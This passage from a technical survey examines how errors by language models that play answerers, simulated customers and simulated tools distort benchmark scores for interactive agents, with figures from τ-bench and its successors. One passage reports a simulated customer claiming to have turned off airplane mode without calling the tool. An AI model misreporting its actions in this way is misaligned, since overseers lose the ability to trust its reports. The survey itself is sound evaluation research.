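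They then compared different answerers on the same questions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94.0% of the clinical questions, almost exactly as often as two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other, so switching models changed the replies about as much as rerunning GPT-5.4 did.

Agreement between models doesn't make their answer right, though. When the secret was a T-Rex and the question was whether it is a living thing, two of the three models answered no and the human annotator answered yes. Presumably the two models answered no because the T-Rex is extinct. When the same question was asked about a Christmas tree, one model answered no, while the other two and the annotator passed. Many of the disagreements were over questions like these, on which a reasonable person might also hesitate.

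The twenty-questions figures in the table come from the comparison with people and rest on a single annotator's labels. For the clinical task, the researchers read 200 replies and found that 7% matched the agent's question to the wrong item and another 5% were borderline. The model typically erred by matching too loosely. For example, when an agent asked what type of hair loss the patient had, the model matched this to the question of whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year. The agent therefore got a small amount of useful information that it had not asked for.

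Of the clinical replies to GPT-5, 5% were clear mismatches, compared with 9% of those to a smaller Qwen model. With about 100 replies for each agent, the difference could easily be due to chance. But vague questions are harder to match than precise ones, so weaker agents could plausibly receive worse answers if they ask vaguer questions. An accuracy figure measured on one agent's questions may therefore not hold for another's. This includes the AR-Bench figure, which was measured on questions from GPT-4o, one of the better players in 2025.

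Finally, Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-5-mini's errors could explain why agents failed. They had two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, answer the questions from 111 games of twenty questions. On the 1,669 turns where both gave the same definite yes or no, GPT-5-mini disagreed with them 0.1% of the time. Only one of the 111 games contained such an error, while the agent lost 72% of its games, so they conclude that wrong answers can't account for the failures.

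This is convincing for outright errors. However, the 0.1% is much lower than the 5% disagreement with the human annotator, probably mainly because of which turns were checked. The check leaves out every question on which either reference model passed or the two differed, and answerers tend to go wrong on such questions, like those about Christmas trees and dinosaurs. A "pass" where a person would have said yes also uses up one of the agent's turns, even though it isn't a false statement. The clinical task had no such test of outcomes, and its replies contained more errors.

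### Whether a stronger answerer is better

The evidence seems to conflict on whether it matters which model answers the questions. Tajwar and colleagues never saw GPT-4o give away a secret or treat Kiev and Kyiv as different answers, while GPT-4o-mini frequently did one or the other. They used GPT-4o-mini only because they could not afford GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with the much stronger GPT-5, ran six agents through all 1,009 games again, and found that no success rate changed by more than 2.6 percentage points.

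The answerer has a harder task in PAPRIKA's city game than in AFFORDANCE 20Q. In the city game it writes free text, keeps the city secret over many turns, decides when the agent has won and relies on its own knowledge of the city, so a weak model can make mistakes in many ways. In AFFORDANCE 20Q it reads a description and writes one word, which leaves a stronger model little room to do better. GPT-5 agreed with people only 2.1 points more often than Qwen3-14B did. A model can still be too weak for this simpler task, since Qwen3-8B was 8.2 points behind Qwen3-14B.

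How much the answerer is allowed to say can matter more than how strong a model it is. In GuessingGame, the agent could ask open questions, such as what the object is made of, but 94% of its questions were yes-or-no, and it found 39.4% of the objects. When Hutson and colleagues required open questions, the same model found 97.4%. An open answer contains more information than a yes or no, but an open question can also lead the answerer to reveal too much, and the success rate alone can't show how much of the gain came from that.

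It is also hard to define what makes a model strong in this role. Zhou and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-405B, judged the puzzle questions better and cost less to run. GPT-5.4 agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-5-mini in the game of twenty questions, but it was less consistent in the clinical task. An evaluator who mainly wants repeatable results might choose GPT-5-mini for that task.

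The small shifts in AFFORDANCE 20Q also deserve a closer look. These are the success rates of the six agents, in percent, with each model answering:

| Agent | Qwen3-14B answers | GPT-5 answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 37.9 | +2.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.4 | 27.9 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 24.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1 | 23.3 | −1.8 |
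| GPT-5-mini | 22.8 | 24.4 | +1.6 |

GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B trade places in the ranking, although Jiang and colleagues write that it is unchanged. The two OpenAI agents and the two Qwen agents all did better when the model answering their questions came from their own developer. No score changed by more than 2.6 points, but GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-14B grew from 8.2 points to 13.2. Each change is small enough to be chance, and four agents are too few to establish a pattern.

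Older results from LMRL Gym hint at the same thing. GPT-4 did better than every specially trained model at twenty questions and the city game, but very badly at Wordle. Abdulhai and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that GPT-3.5 had written the conversations used to train the answering model. Perhaps models from the same family interpret borderline questions the same way, so an agent understands a doubtful "no" as a related model meant it. Until someone tests this properly, evaluators comparing agents from several companies would do well to run at least part of the test with answerers from two different families.

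## What a wrong answer costs over a whole episode

A model answerer that agrees with people on 96% of questions sounds nearly perfect. But an agent asks many questions in an episode, and a single wrong answer can send it after the wrong solution. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, then all $n$ answers in an episode are right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If each answer has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that every answer in an episode is correct is about 44% for 20 answers and 36% for 25, so more than half of the episodes would contain at least one wrong answer. These figures are illustrative calculations, not benchmark measurements. They also don't give the agent's success rate, since some wrong answers are harmless and an agent may recover from others.

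### The information in an unreliable answer

Entropy measures in bits how uncertain something is. If a secret takes the value $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$, its entropy is $\sum_x \mu(x)\log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)}$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a secret drawn from a million equally likely candidates has about 20 bits. For an event that happens with probability $e$, the formula becomes the binary entropy:

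$$H(e) = e\log_2\frac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

At an error rate $e$ of 4%, the entropy of whether an answer is wrong, $H(e)$, is about 0.24 bits. A yes-or-no answer then carries at most $1-H(e)$, or 0.76 bits, so 20 answers give at most about 15 bits instead of 20. That is enough to pick out one candidate among about 36,000, compared with one among about a million if all 20 answers were reliable.

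When 4% of answers are wrong, the agent loses a quarter of the information because it does not know which answers are wrong. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to prove a lower bound on the number of questions. By the end of a game, the questioner has worked out both the secret and which answers were lies, and identifying the lies takes information too. If exactly one of 20 answers is wrong, finding it takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits.

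The following values come from the two formulas, again assuming independent errors.

| Error rate per answer | All 20 answers right | All 25 answers right | Most information in 20 answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 78% | 18.4 |
| 4% | 44% | 36% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 10.6 |
| 15% | 4% | 2% | 7.8 |

No strategy can beat this limit, and most questions fall short of it because they do not split the candidates evenly. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for how much information an answer provides in a version of Battleship where the agent may ask yes-or-no questions in English. If the agent thinks the true answer is yes with probability $p$, the average information gained is $H(e+(1-2e)p) - H(e)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$.

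Fifteen models answered 931 questions that people had asked during the game, and GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common for yes and no, each answer would contain about 0.002 bits of information, too little for any agent to learn anything useful from 20 answers.

### Guessing when the respondent may lie

Mathematicians studied this problem long before language models, as the Rényi-Ulam game. Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if the respondent may lie once. The answer is 25, as *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) explains. There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of 24 answers. Each number accounts for 25 of them, one with no lie and one for a lie in each position, so 24 questions can distinguish only about 671,000 numbers. When lies are random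 and occur at rate $e$, Rényi found that a player needs roughly $\log_2 N/(1-H(e))$ questions to find one of $N$ candidates. For a million candidates and a 4% error rate, that is about 26.

These results apply to a player who allows for lies. A strict agent, which crosses out every candidate that an answer contradicts, can eliminate the correct one after a single wrong answer. Suppose the secret number is 300, in a game with numbers up to 1,000, and the respondent wrongly says that it is greater than 500. The agent then asks whether it is greater than 750, 625, 563 and so on, and always gets a truthful no. After about nine of these answers, only 501 is left.

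A long run of identical answers suggests that an earlier answer was wrong. If the secret were above 500, a run like this would happen only about once in 500 games. Dagan and colleagues use this in their strategy. After each question, their player checks the next few answers, and if they all point the same way, it asks the original question several more times and takes the majority answer.

An agent that weights candidates keeps all of them and adjusts their weights after each answer. In the rule that Grand and colleagues use, it multiplies a candidate's weight by $1-e$ if the candidate fits the answer and by $e$ if it does not, where $e$ is the error rate. If $e$ is 4% and two candidates start with equal weights, one wrong answer leaves the true candidate with 1/24 the weight of a rival that fits. The next correct answer that separates the two makes their weights equal again, and another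 gives the true candidate 24 times the rival's weight.

The two agents can also differ over the final guess. In *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle*, Burin and Shayevitz (2017) let a player put one yes-or-no question to an unreliable helper before guessing the candidates one by one. Asking about the most likely candidate can be useless, because it may still be the most likely after a no. If an agent is 97% sure that the city is Kyiv and hears no from an answerer with a 4% error rate, it should still give Kyiv a probability of about 57%. A strict agent would rule Kyiv out, and so lose the right answer if the no was wrong. Ardimanov, Shayevitz and Tamo (2018) proved in *Minimum Guesswork with an Unreliable Oracle* that, for every error rate, the best question is whether the right candidate has an odd or an even place in the list ordered by probability.

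A simpler precaution is to ask every question three times and use the majority answer. Suppose a game has 256 equally likely candidates and a limit of 25 turns, and each answer has an independent 4% chance of being wrong. A strict agent asks eight questions, each of which halves the candidates, and finds the secret in 72% of games. An agent that asks each question three times uses 24 turns and finds it in 96%. If an oracle function gave the answers, both would always win. With 512 candidates, the repeating agent would need 27 turns and exceed the limit, while the strict agent would still win every game if the answers were exact.

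Agents therefore score higher if they distrust the unreliable answerer. That may be fair in a test meant to predict how an agent questions patients, who do misremember things, provided the answerer's mistakes resemble theirs. In a test of deduction it distorts the scores, especially if the agent is told in the rules that the answers are true, because the strict agent would then score lower for believing the rules.

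An agent can also waste turns by distrusting reliable answers. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a program that tracks probabilities. In one task, the program had to learn a simulated user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user preferred. The user answered by a fixed rule, but the program treated the answers as slightly noisy, so it could use a turn to ask about the same pair again and learn nothing. Li and colleagues barred repeated questions in the other two tasks.

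Grand and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring the answerer's accuracy first. They used GPT-5 to answer all the agents and, based on that measurement, set $e$ to 10% in their weighing method. They suggest that a better agent would estimate the error rate during the game, since people adjust to how reliable their partner seems. To test that skill, an evaluator could vary the error rate and tell the agent that some answers may be false.

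### One wrong answer, several wrong conclusions

An agent often infers facts it never asked about, and a wrong answer can make those inferences wrong too. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculated how far such errors spread. They call the source of answers a noisy oracle, meaning a language model or a person who may be wrong, unlike the exact oracle functions of the number game.

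In the main example, a program sorts citations into groups that refer to the same paper. It asks a language model whether two citations match and skips every pair whose answer follows from earlier ones. Suppose A, B and C all refer to one paper. The model correctly matches A with B but wrongly says that B and C differ. The program then concludes, without asking, that A and C differ too. One wrong answer has led to two wrong conclusions, and no contradiction reveals the mistake because they are consistent with each other.

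The program, like the strict agent, never revisits an answer. Gui and Shen compare its expected number of wrong conclusions with the number expected if it asked every question and accepted each answer separately. Their exact results hold for small error rates, where two errors in one run are rare.

For simple if-then rules, skipping questions does no extra harm on average if the order is random. A wrong answer that could corrupt $k$ facts does so only if its question comes before those about the other $k-1$ facts, because a correct answer to any of those would settle it. This happens with probability $1/k$, so the wrong answer corrupts one fact on average. This no longer holds when a rule needs several premises at once. If 1,024 two-premise rules share one premise, a wrong answer about that premise corrupts about 28 facts on average.

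In the citation task, the number of pairs that a wrong answer affects depends on the order of the questions. With eight citations of one paper, an error that splits off a single citation makes seven pairs wrong, and one that splits them into two groups of four makes 16 pairs wrong. Comparing every citation with one fixed citation keeps the expected number of wrong pairs below twice the number expected from asking about every pair. For 100 citations, asking in random order leads to about ten times as many wrong pairs as asking about every pair. Starting with the most similar pairs can be worse still, because it tends to link citations in long chains that a single error cuts in two.

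Simulations with 100 citations and many simultaneous errors showed the same pattern. At a 10% error rate, the program wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs when it used a fixed citation and 45.8% when it used a random order.

Gui and Shen then used real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which was wrong on 6.6% of 62,423 pairs. The fixed citation led to 1.23 wrong pairs per wrong answer and the random order to 2.31. Starting with the most similar pairs led to 0.85, although the theory implied it was a poor choice. The model was wrong on 2.2% of the pairs that this order relied on, compared with more than 8% for the other two. When Gui and Shen moved the errors to random pairs but kept the number for each paper the same, the figure for the most-similar-first order rose to 3.48.

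These multipliers do not carry over directly to interactive tests, where the agent usually gives one final answer and can change its mind before then. But an agent in a detective case can face the same danger if it wrongly clears a suspect early on and never reconsiders, because everything it then infers about the other suspects starts from a false premise.

### When errors are not independent

The result with real answers shows how misleading the assumption of independent errors can be. The assumption matters most for an agent that repeats its questions. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) proves that majority votes work when each repetition is an independent draw. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) describes persistent noise, where repeating a question always gets the same answer. A language model that answers at temperature zero comes close to this, particularly if it sees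 only the latest question, as in AR-Bench's situation puzzles. With persistent noise, the agent that asks every question three times in the 256-candidate game would win 72% of games, the same as the strict agent, but use three times as many turns.

Making the replies more random does not necessarily help. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and randomly sampled 15 more answers to each. They call an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

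Reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Both studies used exam-like questions. Althoubi's measure is of little use for yes-or-no games, where all wrong answers to a question are the same, but it is more relevant to a witness who answers in sentences.

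Asking a different model is more promising than asking the same one again. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. An evaluator can therefore check answers with a second model, but the agent has only one answerer. It can reword the question or ask a different one about the same fact. If the secret is a T-Rex, "Has it ever been alive?" may get a better answer than asking "Is it a living thing?" again.

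Errors also cluster on particular secrets, such as the T-Rex, which changes the first calculation. Suppose the answerer is wrong 20% of the time for a fifth of the secrets and never for the rest. The average error rate is still 4%, but about 80% of 20-question episodes are free of errors instead of 44%. The errors affect almost entirely the same fifth of the tasks in every run, so averaging more runs does not remove their effect.

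An agent may also get worse answers from a model if it refers back to earlier turns, as a person would, than if it spells everything out. In Battleship, Grand and colleagues separated simple questions, which can be answered from the board alone, from those that were vague, ambiguous or dependent on the conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o answered 72.8% of the simple questions correctly and 60.4% of the others, while people scored 92.8% and 91.9%.

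### When errors change the ranking

Errors that affect every agent equally shrink the differences between agents but keep their order. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates this effect for a judge that sometimes marks episodes wrongly. If the judge correctly marks a share $Se$ of real successes and a share $Sp$ of real failures, and both shares are the same for two agents, the measured gap between them is the true gap times $Se + Sp - 1$. With $Se$ at 95% and $Sp$ at 90%, true success rates of 60% and 50% become measured rates of 61% and 52.5%. If the judge correctly marks only 70% of the weaker agent's failures, that agent's measured rate rises to 62.5%, above the stronger agent's 61%.

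Even a constant rate of wrong answers from the environment can affect agents differently. Suppose that with perfect answers, one agent would solve 60% of the tasks, asking 20 questions in each, and another would solve 50%, asking ten. If each answer has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, and any wrong answer makes the agent fail the task, the first agent scores about 27% and the second about 33%, which reverses their ranking. The ranking would be more likely to hold if the agents asked similar questions, asked the same number of them, and recovered from mistakes equally well.

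Two judges with the same accuracy can also produce different rankings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of comparisons between two models. The errors damaged the rankings much more when the two models differed greatly in quality than when they were close. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

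A judge's errors can have little effect on a ranking. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image-generating models, reports an audit in which people corrected the judge's errors for five models. The leader stayed first, and no model moved by more than one place.

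## A language model that plays the user

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a goal, so it has to do more than a model answerer, which only answers the question it is given. In one airline task, the model plays Sophia Silva, who wants to book the same flight she had on May 10 but doesn't know its number. She wants to bring a second passenger, but will travel alone if the price is above 500 dollars, and she will pay only with one of her certificates. The model has to make the request, choose when to mention each of these details, turn down anything Sophia would not accept, and end the conversation when she has what she wants.

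A model that answers questions typically errs by giving a false answer. A model that simulates a user can also reveal true information too early, forget part of the request, or end the conversation before the agent has finished.

### Simulated users before language models

Researchers built simulated users long before language models could play the user, because a dialogue system needed about ten thousand conversations for training and a typical recorded collection held about a thousand. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a design that later became widely used. The program keeps an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say, and always takes the next items from the top.

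In one example, the user wants a bar in the centre of town that serves beer, and wants its name, address and phone number. The agenda starts with three requirements to state (a bar, beer, central), followed by three details to ask for and a goodbye at the bottom. The program takes the top two items and asks for a bar serving beer. The system offers a wine bar instead and asks about the price range. The program adds two items to the top of the agenda, a correction about the drink and, below it, a request for somewhere cheap, but uses only the correction in its reply. When the system asks whether beer is right, the program adds a yes and then uses three items at once: yes, cheap, and in the centre. The system names Murphy's on Main Square. The program now has the name and address, so it deletes those two questions, asks for the phone number and says goodbye.

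The agenda-based simulator randomly chooses how many items to take from its stack each time, and hand-set probabilities govern what each reply adds to the stack. For this reason, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects to the common description of such simulators as rule-based.

A stack like this does not lose a pending request or reach the goodbye early. But the program handles coded items such as "area = central" rather than sentences, and someone has to design rules for each new subject. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes this design work as laborious and error-prone. A language model can discuss any subject in ordinary English, but it has to infer what it still needs to say from the conversation unless someone adds a separate record.

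### τ-bench: a model talks and a program keeps the records

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe the design of the customer-service test whose scoring faults came up earlier. The company Sierra released it in 2024, and one of its shop tasks works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives an instruction that the agent can't see. It is to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".
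2. GPT-4 opens the conversation. It sees the messages but not the database or the agent's tool calls.
3. The agent has the shop's written policy and 15 tools for reading and changing the database. At each step it sends a message or calls a tool, up to 30 times. The tools are Python functions, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect.
4. GPT-4 ends the episode by writing a stop marker.
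5. A program checks the final database and the agent's messages. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the only change to the database should be the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card. The messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts.

The language model writes the user's messages, while code stores the facts and computes the score. The conversation can therefore differ from run to run without changing the right answer, as long as the instruction leads to exactly one outcome. If the instruction did not mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the program would mark one of them wrong. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks that it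 rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that using a single agent may have biased the tasks.

Because the parts are separate, researchers can also replace one of them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), for instance, used people instead of a language model to play the customer and left the agent and the scoring unchanged.

The scoring code rewards an agent that does nothing, and it also leaves the correct solution in the database after scoring. As a result, when Chen (2026) scored episodes a second time in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, the success rate was 94.3% instead of 65.5%. Even without these bugs, the code could not distinguish the agent's mistakes from the simulated customer's. If the simulated customer doesn't ask for the refund, the database ends up wrong and the episode counts as the agent's failure.

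### τ²-bench: a customer with a phone

The customers in τ-bench can only talk. If an agent asked one of them what was on their phone's screen, the model playing the customer would have to make up an answer unless the instruction included it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have a mock phone, a program that stores settings such as airplane mode and the state of the SIM card. GPT-4.1 plays the customer and has 15 tools for reading the phone and 15 for changing it.

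In a published episode, code switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card in a customer's phone. GPT-4.1, playing the customer, complains that the phone shows "No Service". The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. GPT-4.1 calls a tool that returns about ten readings, then tells the agent that airplane mode is on and there is no signal. The readings also show that the SIM card is invalid, but GPT-4.1 does not mention this because the agent has not asked. The agent has the customer switch off airplane mode, which does not help, then check the SIM card, and then take it out and put it back. The phone now shows full signal, and the customer says thank you and ends the conversation. A program confirms that the phone has service.

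The readings come from the program's state, but GPT-4.1 still determines which ones the agent receives and how they are worded. Its instructions are to use a tool only when the agent asks, to do one thing at a time and never to invent a result. Without such limits, the simulated customer might repair the phone on its own, and the test would measure GPT-4.1 instead of the agent.

The test is formally a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process in which two players each have their own tools and their own limited view of a shared state. Some actions by one player affect the other. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the customer's account, the customer's phone can then connect abroad.

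Code also builds the tasks. Each small fault, such as a dislodged SIM card, has functions that cause it, repair it and check that it is gone. A program combines compatible faults into 2,285 tasks and verifies that each is solved once all the repairs are made, and not before. The standard test uses 114 of them.

### How often the simulated customer goes wrong

Barres and colleagues had two people read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The readers looked for places where the customer broke its general guidelines or its instruction, misused a tool, or said something unnatural or inconsistent. A mistake by the simulated customer is a critical simulator error if it makes the task impossible to complete.

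| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulator errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| *Kind of error:* | | | |
| Broke the rules of the conversation | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out a requirement | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

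In one critical error, the simulated customer confirmed a change to an order and wrote the stop marker in the same message, so the episode ended before the agent could make the change. In another, the customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but agreed to look for other flights instead.

The published table lists three critical errors in telecom, and the text gives the rate as 6%, but the table's caption reports none. The table and text are probably right, because the appendix describes a critical telecom error in which the customer accepted a transfer to a human technician, then ended the conversation before the agent could transfer them.

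Yao and colleagues had judged the simulated customer in τ-bench much more favourably. They tried four ways of prompting it, read 50 failed airline episodes for each, and blamed the customer for only 2% to 4% of the failures. The 13% is a share of all conversations, not just failed ones, so the disagreement is larger than it first appears. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, so if every critical error led to a failure, the customer would have caused about 30% of the failures. The two reviews used different models and instructions. The earlier one also assigned each failure to a single cause, and its readers may have blamed the agent when both sides had made a mistake.

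Error rates look even lower when counted per reply. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents that use software tools can ask a simulated user for help, reviewers judged 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) incorrect, though the chance of at least one error grows with the number of replies in a conversation.

### Whether the tools explain the drop

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the domain's design, in which the phone and its tools constrain what the customer does. The kinds of error partly support this explanation, since invented details disappeared, as we would expect if the customer can look at the phone instead of making up what it shows.

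But left-out requirements disappeared too, and the tasks may explain that better than the tools do. Sophia Silva has a price limit, a fallback if the price is too high, a seating preference and a rule about payment. A typical telecom customer wants the phone to work and has one or two conditions, such as not changing the data plan, so there is less to leave out. The fall in critical errors, from six in 50 conversations to three, is weak evidence because it could easily be due to chance. The fall in all errors, from 20 to 8, is less likely to be due to chance.

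A fair comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only the tools. Researchers could write the phone's readings into the customer's instruction and remove the tools, or give the airline customers something to look at, such as a mock inbox with their bookings. Barres and colleagues write that they have not yet studied how to extend their method to the airline and retail tasks.

Newer results make it doubtful that tools are enough. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), seven models played the customer in 375 tasks from the latest version of the benchmark, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the customer had followed every applicable instruction. All seven had their lowest rates of full compliance in telecom, where they ranged from 25% to 78%, compared with 65% to 93% in retail.

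The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecom customer gave a name and phone number in its opening message. A phone tool can't prevent that, and it didn't always stop the model from making up actions. In another episode, the small open model Gemma-26B, playing the customer, told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode and had waited a bit, but it had not called the tool and airplane mode stayed on. The tool can return the phone's actual state, but the model still has to call it and report the result accurately. Code could catch some of these cases by comparing the customer's claimed actions with the log of its tool calls.

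Such faults do not reliably show up in the agent's score. In 24.4% of the successful episodes, the customer had broken an instruction. Early disclosure lowered the success rate by only about four points on average, but in successful episodes it saved the agent about one tool call, so the agent got the same credit for an easier task. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and judged the episodes, and one person checked only a small sample of its judgments, so the exact rates are less certain than the logged tool calls.

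### Taking the customer away

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a ticket describing the problem and what would count as a solution, and it could operate the phone itself. The faults, the phone and the final check stayed the same. When the agents had to guide a customer, their success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a customer, so it must have solved about 52% alone.

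The gap measures how much worse an agent does when it has to work through someone else. It has to ask the customer for every reading, explain every step in words and rely on the customer's report of what happened. An agent that fails alone has either not worked out the repair or not carried it out properly, and better conversation would not help it.

Removing the customer also removes the customer's mistakes, so the comparison does not isolate the agent's skill at communicating. If 6% of telecom conversations contain a critical error, these errors could account for up to about six of GPT-4.1's 18 points, although that estimate is based on three cases. With the ticket, the agent also does not have to find out what the customer wants.

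Another version restored the simulated customer but gave the agent the correct sequence of tool calls for both sides, so the agent no longer had to work out the repair. Both models did better than in the normal test, and o4-mini improved more. The remaining failures come from carrying out a known plan with another party, and they include any that the simulated customer caused.

Having a customer lowered success by roughly 30 to 40 points in shorter tasks and by less than 20 in longer ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck in long tasks. But success with a customer was already close to zero in tasks that needed more than seven actions, so the drop there could not have been much larger.

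All these scores are from 2025. In Jain and Sandhu's runs, GPT-5.5 solved between 83% and 97% of the telecom tasks, depending on which model played the customer. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated. The 18- and 25-point differences therefore don't apply to current agents, but evaluators can run the same comparison on harder tasks.

### τ³-bench: corrected tasks and a caller on a bad line

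In March 2026 Sierra released a third version. According to its *τ³-Bench* announcement, this version adds a banking domain and corrects many of the old airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some had listed the wrong actions as correct, and others had ambiguous instructions. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and users of the benchmark, including Anthropic, contributed others. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks as clean.

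Such faults are easy to mistake for bad behaviour by the agent or the customer. An ambiguous instruction can produce a different customer in each run, and a wrong expected action makes an agent fail for acting correctly. Even one error in the expected actions matters because most of these actions change the database. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that each additional deviation in such an action cut an agent's odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and 96% in retail.

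A model playing the user may not follow its instruction even after the instruction is corrected. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on the τ³-bench tasks by returning to the agenda of 2007. One model turns the customer's instruction into a stack of tasks. At each turn, a language model chooses whether to add, remove or change an item or leave the stack alone, and code carries out the operation. The model then writes the customer's next message with the updated stack in its context.

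In the retail tasks, this customer violated a constraint in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for five other designs. The lowest of those five rates came from a design that also kept a record of progress but had a model rewrite it as text each turn. The stack helped much less with conditions, such as what to do if an item is out of stock, where the error rate was 11.7%, against 12.6% to 14.7% for the others. Even when a condition is listed, the model still has to judge whether it applies.

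A more faithful customer can raise or lower the agent's score. With the largest model playing the customer, success rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in the retail tasks compared with the standard simulator, but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in the airline tasks. Both results are plausible, because a customer who remembers every request gives the agent a fair chance to fulfil them all, while one who doesn't reveal things early or give in when the agent struggles removes help the agent didn't deserve. Qwen3-235B was both the agent and the judge of the customer's behaviour, so the behaviour figures would be more convincing with a judge from another model family.

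In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the voice version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 writes the customer's words and code controls how they sound. Speech software reads the words aloud in a chosen accent, and ordinary code adds street noise, compresses the sound as a telephone line would and drops some of the audio. The benchmark divides each call into steps of 200 milliseconds, in which the agent and the customer each send that much audio and can talk over each other.

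Code makes the caller wait for a fixed period of silence before replying, one second by default. While the agent is speaking, a language model decides from time to time whether the caller should interrupt or murmur in agreement. The call does not have to run in real time, so a slow but capable model can play the caller without leaving awkward pauses.

This lets researchers give the agent the same task on a clean line and on a bad one, or change only the accent. In the first results, three voice agents solved 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. Accents lowered success rates the most overall, but they hardly affected Google's agent, while xAI's success rate fell by 38% relative to its rate on a clean line. According to Sierra's *τ-voice* report, the best voice agent had reached 67% by April 2026,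 a rise of 29 points in about two months.

With a fixed seed, every agent receives the same pattern of noise and dropped audio, although GPT-4.1's words may still vary. The simulated calls still differ from real ones. The accents come from synthetic voices rather than recorded speakers, and the caller receives the agent's words as text, so only the agent can mishear.

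## A language model that plays the tools and the world

The mock phone in τ²-bench is a program, so someone had to decide in advance what it stores and how each setting affects the signal. Programming a copy of a bank, a hospital's records system or a Linux computer would take far more work. A simulated tool avoids most of this work. When the agent calls it, a language model writes the output that the real tool would have returned.

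*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems as text world models. A text world model receives a state and an action and returns a description of what follows, such as a web page, terminal output or an online service's reply. It predicts the result, whereas an oracle function computes it.

A typical simulated tool works in four steps:

1. The model receives a specification of the tool, which lists the permitted calls and what each returns, and usually a description of the starting state.
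2. It also receives the calls and outputs so far.
3. It writes the output for the agent's latest call.
4. A program or a second model checks the output against the specification and the earlier outputs. Many simple versions leave this step out.

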